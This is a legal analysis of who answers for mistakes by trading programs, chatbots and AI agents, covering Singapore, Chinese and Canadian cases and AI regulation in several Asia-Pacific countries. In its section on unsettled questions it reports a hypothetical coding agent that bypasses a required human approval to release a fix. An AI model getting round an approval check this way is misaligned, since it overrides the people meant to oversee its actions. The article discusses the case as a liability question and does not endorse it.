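Regulators can penalise a bank for controlling its AI badly, but those penalties don't determine who pays when a machine makes a bad deal with another company. Courts have had few chances to rule on that question. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled on cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at an absurd price. In December 2025, a court in the Chinese city of Hangzhou decided whether an AI company had to honour its chatbot's promise to pay a user 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400). Neither case involved an agent built on a language model, but lawyers now start from rulings like these when they ask who is responsible for what such an agent does.

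### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its program set these offers using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading company incorporated in England and Wales, used a program that placed its orders on the exchange without anyone approving them.

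According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's ruling in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer receive outside prices, so it stopped placing new offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. Over the next six days, the existing offers gradually ran out.

B2C2's program normally calculated its price from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed it, had foreseen that there might be too few offers, so he gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to keep it running. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

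On 19 April, because offers were scarce, Quoine's system flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as borrowers who might not be able to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the going rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

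### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one party from a contract if the other party knew about its mistake. Singapore has a version in common law and another in equity, a more flexible body of rules that courts developed to prevent unfair results:

| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party knew | It actually knew of the mistake | A reasonable person in its position would have known |
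| What else the mistaken party must show | The mistake was about a term of the contract, such as the price | The other party behaved unconscionably |
| Result | There was never a contract | The court can set the contract aside |

Nobody on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so four of the five judges asked whether Boonen had programmed the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, because otherwise a programmer who discovered an error later could let the program keep running and profit from it.

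The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority also held that the two customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract. The programs that made the trades had worked as designed, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

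Quoine wanted the court to ask what the traders would have agreed if they had met in person. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the price and the state of the market. The answer was easy here because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he didn't think the parties had agreed to accept whatever their computers did.

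He relied on equity so that a court could still refuse to reverse a trade if doing so would hurt an innocent third party. That was a real possibility, since B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades.

Mance also argued that the majority had set an almost impossible test. Quoine would have had to prove that Boonen knew in advance that any trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. The objection is strong because a programmer can nearly always give an innocent reason for having a fallback. But the majority's approach gives companies more certainty. Under Mance's, they would have to wait for a judge to decide which deals were too strange to enforce.

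### Why the reasoning fits AI agents poorly

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority relied on this to trace the strange price back to the person who had typed it in and ask why he had done so.

The main difficulty with a language-model agent is probably that nobody chooses its individual answers. If an agent offered ether at 10 bitcoin, a court could question the people who trained the model, built the agent and wrote its instructions, and find that none of them had picked the number. An agent may also respond differently to the same request on different days. Engineers can make its answers much more consistent, but that would not mean anyone had chosen them.

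The majority's wording suggests a way around this, because it also counts what "the person running the algorithm" knew before the contract. For an AI agent, that person could be the deployer. Suppose a company's staff notice that its sales agent accepts obviously mistyped orders but leave it running because the orders are profitable. A court could hold that knowledge against the company in a dispute over later orders, without asking what any programmer intended.

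It is unclear whether courts will do this. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, calls it an open question whether the *Quoine* analysis applies to agents. The paper points out that an agent may make choices that its programmer and user never considered, and that the company controlling it might use this unpredictability to deny liability.

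### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou case began on 29 June 2025, when a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan province and it described a campus that didn't exist. According to Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in People's Court Daily, Liang told the chatbot it was wrong, but it insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. When he showed it the college's own admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

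Liang did so on 25 July, according to Zhejiang Legal Daily's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026). He asked for 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the chatbot, arguing that it had misled him and promised compensation. The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed.

The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

1. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make the promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger.
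2. The company had not used the chatbot as a tool for making or communicating such a promise.
3. Given common understanding and business practice, Liang could not reasonably rely on a promise that the chatbot had generated at random.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the chatbot generated.

The last three depend on how the company used its chatbot. They would be much weaker if a shop had set up a chatbot to offer discounts and it offered one that was too large.

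### The standard of care in Hangzhou

Liang also claimed that the false information had harmed him. The court first decided that the chatbot was a service rather than a product, so he had to prove that the company was at fault. The court's reasons included the company's limited ability to predict and control the chatbot's output, and the risk that stricter liability would hold back the industry.

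The court then set out the duties of a generative AI provider. The provider has a strict duty to screen out content the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and must do so at the right moment when important interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't have to guarantee that they are correct. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court expects more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

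The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care. Liang offered no evidence of a loss, and the court concluded that the false answer had not affected his decision about where to apply.

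Companies should be cautious about relying on this ruling, because it comes from a court of first instance and doesn't formally bind other Chinese courts. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, so outsiders know the reasoning mainly through the court's announcement and press reports. A warning and a standard technique were enough for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but a court could reasonably expect more from a company whose agent does one job and can spend money.

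### Why Air Canada had to pay

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, a customer booked flights after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded him C$650.88 because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate.

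The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest:

| | Hangzhou | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot got wrong | A fact about somebody else's college | The airline's own refund rules |
| Main legal claims | A binding promise, and harm from false information | Negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that causes loss) |
| What the user did | Checked the answer and found the error | Bought tickets |
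| Proven loss | None | The difference in fare |

Jake Moffatt, the customer, only had to show that Air Canada's chatbot had given him false information through the airline's carelessness, and that he had reasonably relied on it. He didn't need to show that the chatbot could make a contract for the airline. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website. As Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the tribunal replied that a customer couldn't be expected to know which part of the site to believe.

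Neither decision treated the chatbot as a legal person, but this had opposite effects. The chatbot in the Hangzhou case could not make a promise, while the airline in the Canadian case could not shift blame to its chatbot by calling it a separate legal entity.

Suppose a bank in China has a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer she can withdraw a fixed deposit early without a penalty, and she loses 3,000 yuan in interest by doing so. Her case would resemble Moffatt's more than Liang's, because the bank could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own rules and she would have a loss to prove. The Hangzhou ruling doesn't guarantee that she would win, but it protects the bank less than the headline suggests.

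### An order for ten times too many towels

Suppose a hotel in Singapore tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 300 towels. The supplier sells them in packs of ten, at S$120 a pack. The agent fails to account for the pack size and orders 300 packs, so the hotel gets 3,000 towels and a bill for S$36,000 instead of S$3,600.

Whether the hotel has to pay depends on its contract with the supplier. *Quoine* suggests that a contract can exist even though nobody at the hotel knew about the order. The hotel would also struggle to argue that the order wasn't its own. Unlike the Hangzhou company, which never set up its chatbot to promise money, the hotel set up its agent to place orders, and the supplier had good reason to take them seriously.

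The hotel could argue unilateral mistake. It has one advantage over Quoine's customers, because the quantity is a term of the contract and its agent didn't do what the hotel intended. But the result would also depend on who accepted the order and what they knew:

| Who accepts the order | Likely result under *Quoine* |
|---|---|
| A clerk who realises that it is probably a mistake and ships the towels without asking | No contract |
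| A clerk who doesn't notice anything odd | The hotel must pay, unless the mistake was obvious and the supplier behaved unconscionably |
| A fixed program that accepts any order it can fill | The hotel must pay, unless the programmer meant to exploit mistaken orders or the supplier learned of this mistake in time |
| The supplier's own AI agent | Unclear |

The supplier has no general duty to check whether the hotel needs so many towels. *Quoine* quotes an earlier Singapore ruling that parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care. Even Mance's approach might not help the hotel, because a hotel opening a new wing might well need 3,000 towels, whereas no sensible trader would pay 250 times the market price for ether.

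The hotel could protect itself by agreeing in advance on a right to cancel. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and negotiates the right to reverse them within that week. The supplier has to agree to this, because a condition posted only on the hotel's own website could fail as Quoine's warning did.

### Does the software vendor owe compensation?

If the contract is binding, the supplier is entitled to its S$36,000, whoever caused the error. The hotel may then try to recover its loss from the vendor that sold it the agent. If the hotel resells the 2,700 extra towels, which cost S$32,400, for S$20,000, it has lost S$12,400.

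The hotel's claim against the vendor depends first on their contract. If the vendor promised that the agent would hold every order above S$5,000 for approval, and the agent didn't, the hotel has a good claim. Its claim is much weaker if the vendor promised only access to the software and excluded liability for mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a commentary by an American law firm, reports that a major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake. Singapore law limits some exclusions of this kind, but a hotel shouldn't count on a court to rewrite a contract it signed.

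The vendor may have built the agent on another company's language model. The hotel usually has no contract with that company, so it would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence.

### Was anyone negligent?

To win a negligence claim, the hotel must show that someone owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that wasn't too remote. Its contract with the vendor may narrow or exclude this duty.

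Arguing that nobody predicted this particular error probably wouldn't help the vendor, because the legal test is generally whether the type of loss was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Anyone who sells a purchasing agent can foresee that it will sometimes order the wrong amount.

It is harder to show what caused the error and whether the vendor should have prevented it. If the vendor's software deleted the words "pack of ten" before they reached the language model, the vendor looks careless. But the model may have received those words and misread them even though the vendor had tested it as thoroughly as any competitor would. The supplier might share the blame if it hid the pack size at the bottom of the page. The hotel would need the agent's logs to tell these explanations apart, and the vendor may be the only one that has them.

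The hotel was also careless if it gave the agent no spending limit. If a court held the vendor liable but put 40% of the blame on the hotel, the vendor would pay S$7,440 of the S$12,400.

### Questions no court in the region has settled

As of December 2026, no court in Asia-Pacific appears to have ruled on a contract made by a language-model agent. One unsettled question is whether a company counts as knowing what its agent has noticed. Suppose the supplier's agent writes in its log that 300 packs looks like a mistake, then accepts the order, and no employee reads the log. Companies would have a reason not to read their logs if courts decided that the supplier didn't know, but if courts decided that it did, they would have to work out how far to trust the agent's written reasoning.

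It is also unclear who bears a loss when everyone took reasonable precautions. IMDA's working group discussed a coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a fix. He was off work and unreachable, so the agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. Some members argued that people who build and use agents know that agents act unpredictably, and so accept the risk. On the opposite view, whoever suffers an unforeseeable loss might have to bear it.

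Strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, would spare victims much of the work of finding out what went wrong. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, GovTech's deputy chief executive objects that a careful company would then face the same exposure as a careless one and lose its incentive to test. This seems overstated, because although both would owe the same for any one accident, a company whose agent fails half as often would still pay about half as much in total.

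Courts in the region also have not decided how much a company must do to supervise an agent, or when a warning that AI makes mistakes stops protecting the company. In Hangzhou, a warning helped a company whose user had lost nothing. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers ask what the court would have required if the false answer had led to someone's death, especially a child's.

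## Legal duties on companies in Singapore, South Korea, Australia and China

Courts decide who pays after a machine makes a mistake, but some duties apply before anything has gone wrong. MAS issued guidelines on AI risk for Singapore's financial institutions in October 2026. South Korea has an AI Basic Act, Australia is adding a disclosure rule to its Privacy Act, and China has regulated automated decisions since 2021 through its Personal Information Protection Law. The four regimes differ most in how they treat advisory use:

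| | Singapore | South Korea | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Guidelines, phased in from October 2027 | Law since 22 January 2026 | Law from 10 December 2026 | Law since 1 November 2021 |
| **Systems covered** | All AI in financial institutions | Mainly "high-impact" and generative AI | Programs that use personal information in significant decisions | Programs that assess people and take decisions about them |
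| **Does advisory use count?** | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Unclear | Yes, if the program contributes substantially | Partly |
| **Human oversight** | Expected, in proportion to the risk | Required for high-impact AI | Not required by this rule | People can refuse a significant decision taken by a program alone |
| **Who answers for third-party AI** | The financial institution | The developer and the firm offering the service | The organisation that arranged to use the program | The organisation that decides how to use the data |
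| **After a breach** | Pressure from the regulator | An order or a fine | Civil penalties | Fines and damages |

Of these four countries' rules, only those of South Korea, Australia and China are binding law. Under the general policy of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), ignoring a guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but it can affect how risky MAS considers the institution. In *From principles to practice*, its commentary on the draft guidelines, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects MAS to assess AI governance in routine inspections.

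### Two deadlines in Singapore

The guidelines apply to every financial institution in Singapore, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, notes that they cover generative AI and AI agents. They don't apply to companies in other industries, such as retailers, which can follow voluntary guidance such as IMDA's agent framework and must still follow general laws on contracts and personal data.

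By 7 October 2027, an institution's board and senior management must have clear responsibilities for AI risk, and the institution must be able to identify its AI, list it in an inventory and rate the risk of each use. The inventory should include each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

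The deadline for controls on the systems themselves is a year later. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* lists human oversight, testing, fairness, cybersecurity and third-party AI among the areas institutions must have in order by 7 October 2028. A bank could therefore rate its loan system as high-risk in 2027 but not have to meet the guidelines on overseeing it until October 2028. MAS's existing rules on technology and outsourcing continue to apply in the meantime.

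### Impact, complexity and reliance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) released draft guidelines for comment on 13 November 2025. Under the draft, institutions should assess each use of AI on three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is how much harm a failure could do to the institution, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, the data and what the institution uses them for. Reliance is how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people oversee it.

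A bank might rate three uses like this:

| Use of AI | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model drafts marketing emails that staff edit | Low | High | Low |
| A language model recommends loan refusals to an officer | High | High | Medium |
| A ten-line formula refuses loans automatically | High | Low | High |

The formula is the simplest of the three systems, but it could do the most damage because nobody reviews its refusals. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), a trade body with about 150 members, including banks and asset managers, objected to using complexity as a main measure of risk mainly for this reason. It also complained that treating every agent as complex makes the measure less useful.

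ASIFMA is right that complexity alone shouldn't make a system high-risk, but complexity does make faults harder to find. An auditor can read all ten lines of the formula and see that it ignores rental income. To find the same fault in a language model, the auditor would have to run many applications through it, and might get different answers on different days. So complexity is a good guide to how much testing a high-impact system needs.

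The Straits Times gives the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy as examples of factors in the final assessment. These correspond to impact and reliance. Since they are only examples, the omission of complexity doesn't mean that MAS dropped it.

### Lighter treatment for low-risk uses

The draft applied the full framework to AI that was an integrated part of a business process and required only basic policies for other uses. ASIFMA objected that this could cover harmless internal tools. For instance, a program that sorts incoming invoices by date is part of a business process, but a mistake would waste a few minutes of someone's time.

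The final guidelines put more emphasis on consequences. According to The Straits Times, basic policies are enough when an AI tool's poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the institution, its customers or other stakeholders. MAS's examples are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. A basic policy might forbid staff to enter confidential or client information into the tool.

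This is a sensible change, but the same tool can fall on either side of the line, depending on how it is used. If a bank employee uses a chatbot to summarise an internal meeting, the summary can leave out a trivial remark without doing harm. But if the meeting was about whether to lend a company S$50 million and the summary leaves out a director's warning, a credit committee that relies on it could approve a bad loan. The bank would have to restrict what staff use the summaries for, as well as what they type into the chatbot.

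MAS expects more stringent scrutiny of AI used for credit decisions and insurance underwriting, with particular attention to bias that could unfairly deny someone a loan or insurance.

### ASIFMA's objections and the final guidelines

ASIFMA supported the general approach, but its 13-page response of 30 January 2026 asked for many changes. Its members would have to pay for the controls, so they have an interest in a narrower scope. MAS accepted some of its points and rejected others:

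| Subject | Draft | ASIFMA's position | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI committee | Required if the institution's overall AI risk is material | Let institutions use existing committees | Existing structures are enough if they provide adequate oversight |
| Time to prepare | 12 months | Acceptable with checklists and templates, but consider phasing | 12 months for the first phase and 24 for the second |
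| Third-party AI | Covers AI that suppliers build into their services | Cover only AI that the institution itself procures | The institution is accountable for all AI in the services it delivers |
| Agents | Covered | Give more guidance on systems with several agents | Covered, with a consultation on further guidance in 2027 |

Letting banks oversee AI through existing committees was a reasonable concession, because a bank's risk committee may be better placed to stop a loan system than a new AI committee whose members know little about lending. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that existing structures must also coordinate across functions, so a bank can't leave AI oversight to its IT department.

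ASIFMA also got some of the practical help it wanted. In March 2026, MAS published a toolkit that an industry consortium had been developing. It includes a handbook of 17 recommendations on putting AI risk management into practice. The toolkit came out before the final guidelines, so a bank that followed it early should check its work against them.

ASIFMA also wanted a shorter inventory entry for low-risk uses, and asked whether a bank would have to list several agents separately if they run on one underlying system. It considered the draft's expectation of reproducible results unrealistic for some models, and preferred that institutions document their methods so that an auditor could follow them. Such documentation would help an auditor understand how a bank tested its loan system, but not why the system refused a particular applicant. To explain a refusal, the bank would have to keep the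 application, the model version and the output.

One of ASIFMA's proposals would have let institutions move AI from a small pilot into use before they had finished evaluating it. This would have weakened the safeguards considerably. A tool that suggests email subject lines could do little harm in that time, but a lending system could refuse hundreds of good applicants before the evaluation revealed the problem.

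### The dispute over third-party AI

ASIFMA argued that suppliers should remain accountable for what they control, and that a bank can't be expected to manage AI that operates entirely within a supplier's systems. Its members also worried about suppliers that often change their products without telling customers.

MAS nevertheless kept the institution accountable. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the institution must obtain adequate assurances from its supplier, assess whether the AI suits the intended use and add its own controls where the assurances fall short. If it can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

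This is better for customers, who usually have no contract with the supplier and may not know it exists. But a small bank has little power to make a global AI company disclose its training data. APRA found that even large Australian firms' contracts often lacked terms on model updates.

A bank can work around some of this. Suppose it runs the same 500 old loan applications through the supplier's system every week, and the system normally recommends refusing 100 of them. One week it recommends refusing 130. The bank then knows the system has changed, even if the supplier never announced an update, and can pause it while it investigates. The test won't detect a change that affects only a kind of applicant missing from the 500, so the bank has to choose the applications carefully.

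ASIFMA also asked when a high-risk system needs a switch that disables it immediately, and when a milder measure, such as slowing it down or redirecting its work, would be enough. For lending, the bank could send every application to an officer, if it still employs enough of them.

### What the 2027 consultation has to settle

The guidelines cover agents without further guidance, but their general expectations leave some difficult questions open. ASIFMA asked for help measuring how risks grow along a chain of agents. Suppose one agent reads a loan applicant's bank statements, a second estimates her income and a third recommends a decision. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 94% of the time. The second agent may also make the first one's mistake harder to see by turning a misread statement into a tidy income figure.

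Two days after the guidelines came out, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, called for controls on AI agents' authority, permissions, identity and accountability, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026). He also said institutions "must be able to ensure" that agents stay within the user's instructions, the institution's policies and its risk limits. The voluntary SAFR model covers much of this for payments. The consultation could turn parts of the model into supervisory expectations, although MAS has not said it will.

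### South Korea's high-impact category

The AI Basic Act applies to companies in every industry, but its strictest duties for business users concern high-impact AI. This is AI that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists, such as healthcare, energy, transport and public services. The list also includes "judgment or evaluation" that significantly affects a person's rights and duties, and the Act gives hiring and loan screening as examples.

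A company that offers a product or service using high-impact AI must tell users beforehand that it uses AI. Under Article 34, the company must also have a risk management plan, take measures to protect users, have people manage and supervise the AI, and keep records of what it has done. It must have a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to develop the AI, as far as technically possible.

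It is uncertain whether this applies to advisory use. An AI system that recommends refusing a loan is evaluating the applicant, so the wording of the Act seems to include it. But the Ministry of Science and ICT also considers whether a person takes part in the final decision. When the Act took effect, the ministry gave highly automated driving, in which the car needs no human driver under set conditions, as its example of high-impact AI already in use. Under the ministry's approach, a loan system could fall outside the category if an officer really decides each application, though a court might read the Act more broadly.

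The Act also distinguishes companies that offer AI products and services from "users", who receive them, and from "affected persons". A bank that buys a tool for its staff to screen loan applicants could count as a user, and the duties in Article 34 would then fall on the supplier. The applicants would be affected persons. Korean civil society groups have criticised this because it protects hospitals and financial companies as users but does less for the patients and customers on whom they use AI. The Act includes a general principle that affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but no fine for breaching it.

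The fines are small, at no more than 30 million won (about US$20,000). They apply to companies that fail to tell users about the AI, fail to appoint a required local representative or disobey an order from the ministry. A company with poor human supervision would therefore first receive an order to correct it. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, but the duties already apply.

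### South Korean rights against automated decisions

South Korea's privacy law gives individuals rights that don't depend on the AI Basic Act or its grace period. Since March 2024, people have been able to ask for an explanation or review of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. They can sometimes refuse the decision, but not if the organisation based it on their consent, a contract or a legal requirement. A bank can usually rely on one of these grounds for a loan application. A separate law on credit information lets people ask about an automated credit assessment, submit information in their favour and request a new calculation.

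Both sets of rights cover assessments or decisions made without human involvement. In an example from the privacy regulator's guidance, rejecting a job applicant based only on an AI interview is a fully automated decision, but a decision that a hiring committee actually makes, using the AI's results for reference, is not. PSG's recruiters reviewed the recordings and transcripts before deciding, so their decisions would probably not count as fully automated.

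### Australia's disclosure rule

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026) describes Australia, like Singapore, as relying mainly on existing obligations and supervisory expectations. The new Privacy Act rule is a narrow exception. It comes from a 2024 amendment and applies to decisions made from 10 December 2026, even if the organisation set up its system before then.

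The rule has three conditions:

1. An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that individual.

If all three conditions are met, the organisation's privacy policy must state what kinds of personal information such programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they contribute to substantially. The rule doesn't mention AI, so it could cover a spreadsheet with a scoring formula. The duty falls on the organisation that arranged to use the program, regardless of who built it.

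Advisory use is clearly included. The government's explanatory memorandum describes the second type of program as a key factor in a person's decision. A program that recommends refusing an application is a key factor, but the word processor an officer uses to type the refusal letter is not. There will be disputes about cases in between, such as a program that only summarises the applicant's bank statements. If the officer reads nothing else, the summary may determine the outcome as much as a recommendation would.

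The rule creates no right to an explanation or to human review, and it doesn't require the organisation to tell applicants that a program was involved in their case. Someone who reads the privacy policy will learn that the bank uses AI for personal loans, but not why it refused their application. The privacy regulator can investigate a breach, and a court can impose civil penalties. The largest penalties can exceed A$50 million for a company, but they are for serious interference with privacy and are unlikely for a careless omission from a policy.

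### China's rules on automated decisions

China's Personal Information Protection Law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess someone's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit, and to make a decision. Article 24 requires the process to be transparent and the results to be fair. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can ask for an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by automated means alone.

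The law applies to AI agents as well as older scoring programs. China's March 2026 security guidance for OpenClaw deals with agents more directly, but it is about securing the software. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a tool that only a bank's own staff use.

The organisation that decides why and how to use personal information is legally responsible. If it hires a supplier to process the data, it must agree on the purpose and method with the supplier and supervise the supplier's work. It must also assess the effects on individuals before using their information for automated decisions, and keep the assessment for at least three years.

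Serious breaches can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the people directly responsible can be fined too. Someone harmed by the misuse of their information can claim damages, which the organisation has to pay unless it proves it was not at fault. In the Hangzhou chatbot case, by contrast, Liang had to prove the company's fault.

The banking regulator's 2020 rules on internet loans also require banks to supplement automatic approval with human review and to define what triggers that review.

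### Japan's voluntary approach

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, contains no fines for companies that use AI badly. It requires businesses to make an effort to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate problems and give advice. Detailed recommendations on oversight are in voluntary guidelines. Japan's privacy and consumer laws still bind companies that use AI, but companies can largely decide for themselves whether to put in writing who is responsible for an agent. In Cybozu's survey, 16% of the large organisations had done so.

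### A loan refusal approved by an officer

Suppose a bank operating in all four countries buys an AI system to screen applications for personal loans. Hana, a freelance illustrator, asks for the equivalent of US$20,000. The system reads her bank statements and credit report and recommends refusal because her income falls every summer. An officer looks at the file, agrees and refuses the loan. The recommendation does not account for the large advance that a publisher pays her every autumn, and the officer overlooks it too.

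In Singapore, from October 2027, the bank would have to list the system in its inventory and rate its risk. The impact is high because MAS includes credit decisions in its examples of high-impact uses. Having an officer involved lowers the bank's reliance on the AI but doesn't make the use low-risk. From October 2028, the bank should also be able to show that officers have the ability and authority to disagree with the system. The guidelines are addressed to the bank, so they give Hana no right to sue if the bank ignores them.

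In South Korea, the bank could argue that the officer's involvement keeps the system out of the high-impact category, or that the bank is only a user of the supplier's product. Because a person took the decision, Hana would also have no right to an explanation under the rules on fully automated decisions. The bank's position is weaker if the officer had no real choice, for example because rejecting a recommendation requires a senior manager's signature.

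In Australia, the bank would have to list personal loans in its privacy policy among the decisions to which a program contributes substantially. Older credit reporting rules would help Hana more. If the bank based its refusal even partly on information from a credit reporting agency, it would have to tell her so in writing and name the agency. She could then check her credit report for errors, but she wouldn't learn about the summer income from the letter.

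In China, Hana could ask for an explanation, although the bank might reply that an officer made the decision, so Article 24 doesn't apply. The bank would need an impact assessment either way, because the law requires one before an organisation processes sensitive information, which includes information about financial accounts.

### Removing the officer

The bank now lets the system refuse applications by itself. Hana gets the same answer for the same reason, but her legal position changes more in some countries than in others:

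| | What changes |
|---|---|
| Singapore | The bank relies more on the AI, so MAS would expect stronger controls. Hana gets no new right. |
| South Korea | The system is more likely to count as high-impact AI. Hana can ask for an explanation or review and submit evidence of her autumn income. |
| Australia | The bank moves personal loans to the list of decisions that a program makes alone. Hana gets no new right under the disclosure rule. |
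| China | The bank can no longer say that an officer decided. Hana can ask for an explanation and refuse a purely automated decision. |

Other rules also limit full automation. APRA expects human involvement in high-risk decisions, so an Australian bank would have to justify removing the officer even though the Privacy Act allows it. In China, the rules on internet loans would require some human review if the bank offered the loan online. The bank might send applicants with irregular incomes to an officer, which would have helped Hana.

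In South Korea and China, the bank therefore has a legal reason to keep an officer in the process, but not necessarily to let the officer review decisions properly. If the system recommends 400 refusals a day and one officer has seven hours to review them, each refusal gets about a minute. The officer's name would be on every decision, and applicants might lose rights they would have had if the bank had admitted that the system was deciding.

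To prevent this, regulators have to look at what the officer does, not just whether there is one. They could ask companies how long reviews take and how often reviewers catch planted errors, such as applications that the system wrongly recommends refusing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects compliance to depend increasingly on evidence that a company's policies work in practice. None of the four regimes sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

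### Review on request

Giving applicants a right to ask for review takes much less of the bank's staff time than having an officer check every refusal, because most people won't ask. If the system refuses 1,000 applicants a month and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every refusal takes 250 hours. If only 10% of those refused ask for a review, it takes 25 hours.

If people with a good case are no more likely than anyone else to ask for a review, the reviews cover only five of the 50 wrong refusals. Even if half of those wrongly refused ask, 25 wrong refusals go unreviewed. Hana might not ask because she assumes that the bank had a good reason, or because she doesn't know that her income pattern was the problem. The bank could improve her chances by giving the main reason in the refusal letter, with a link where she could request a review and send in the publisher's contract.
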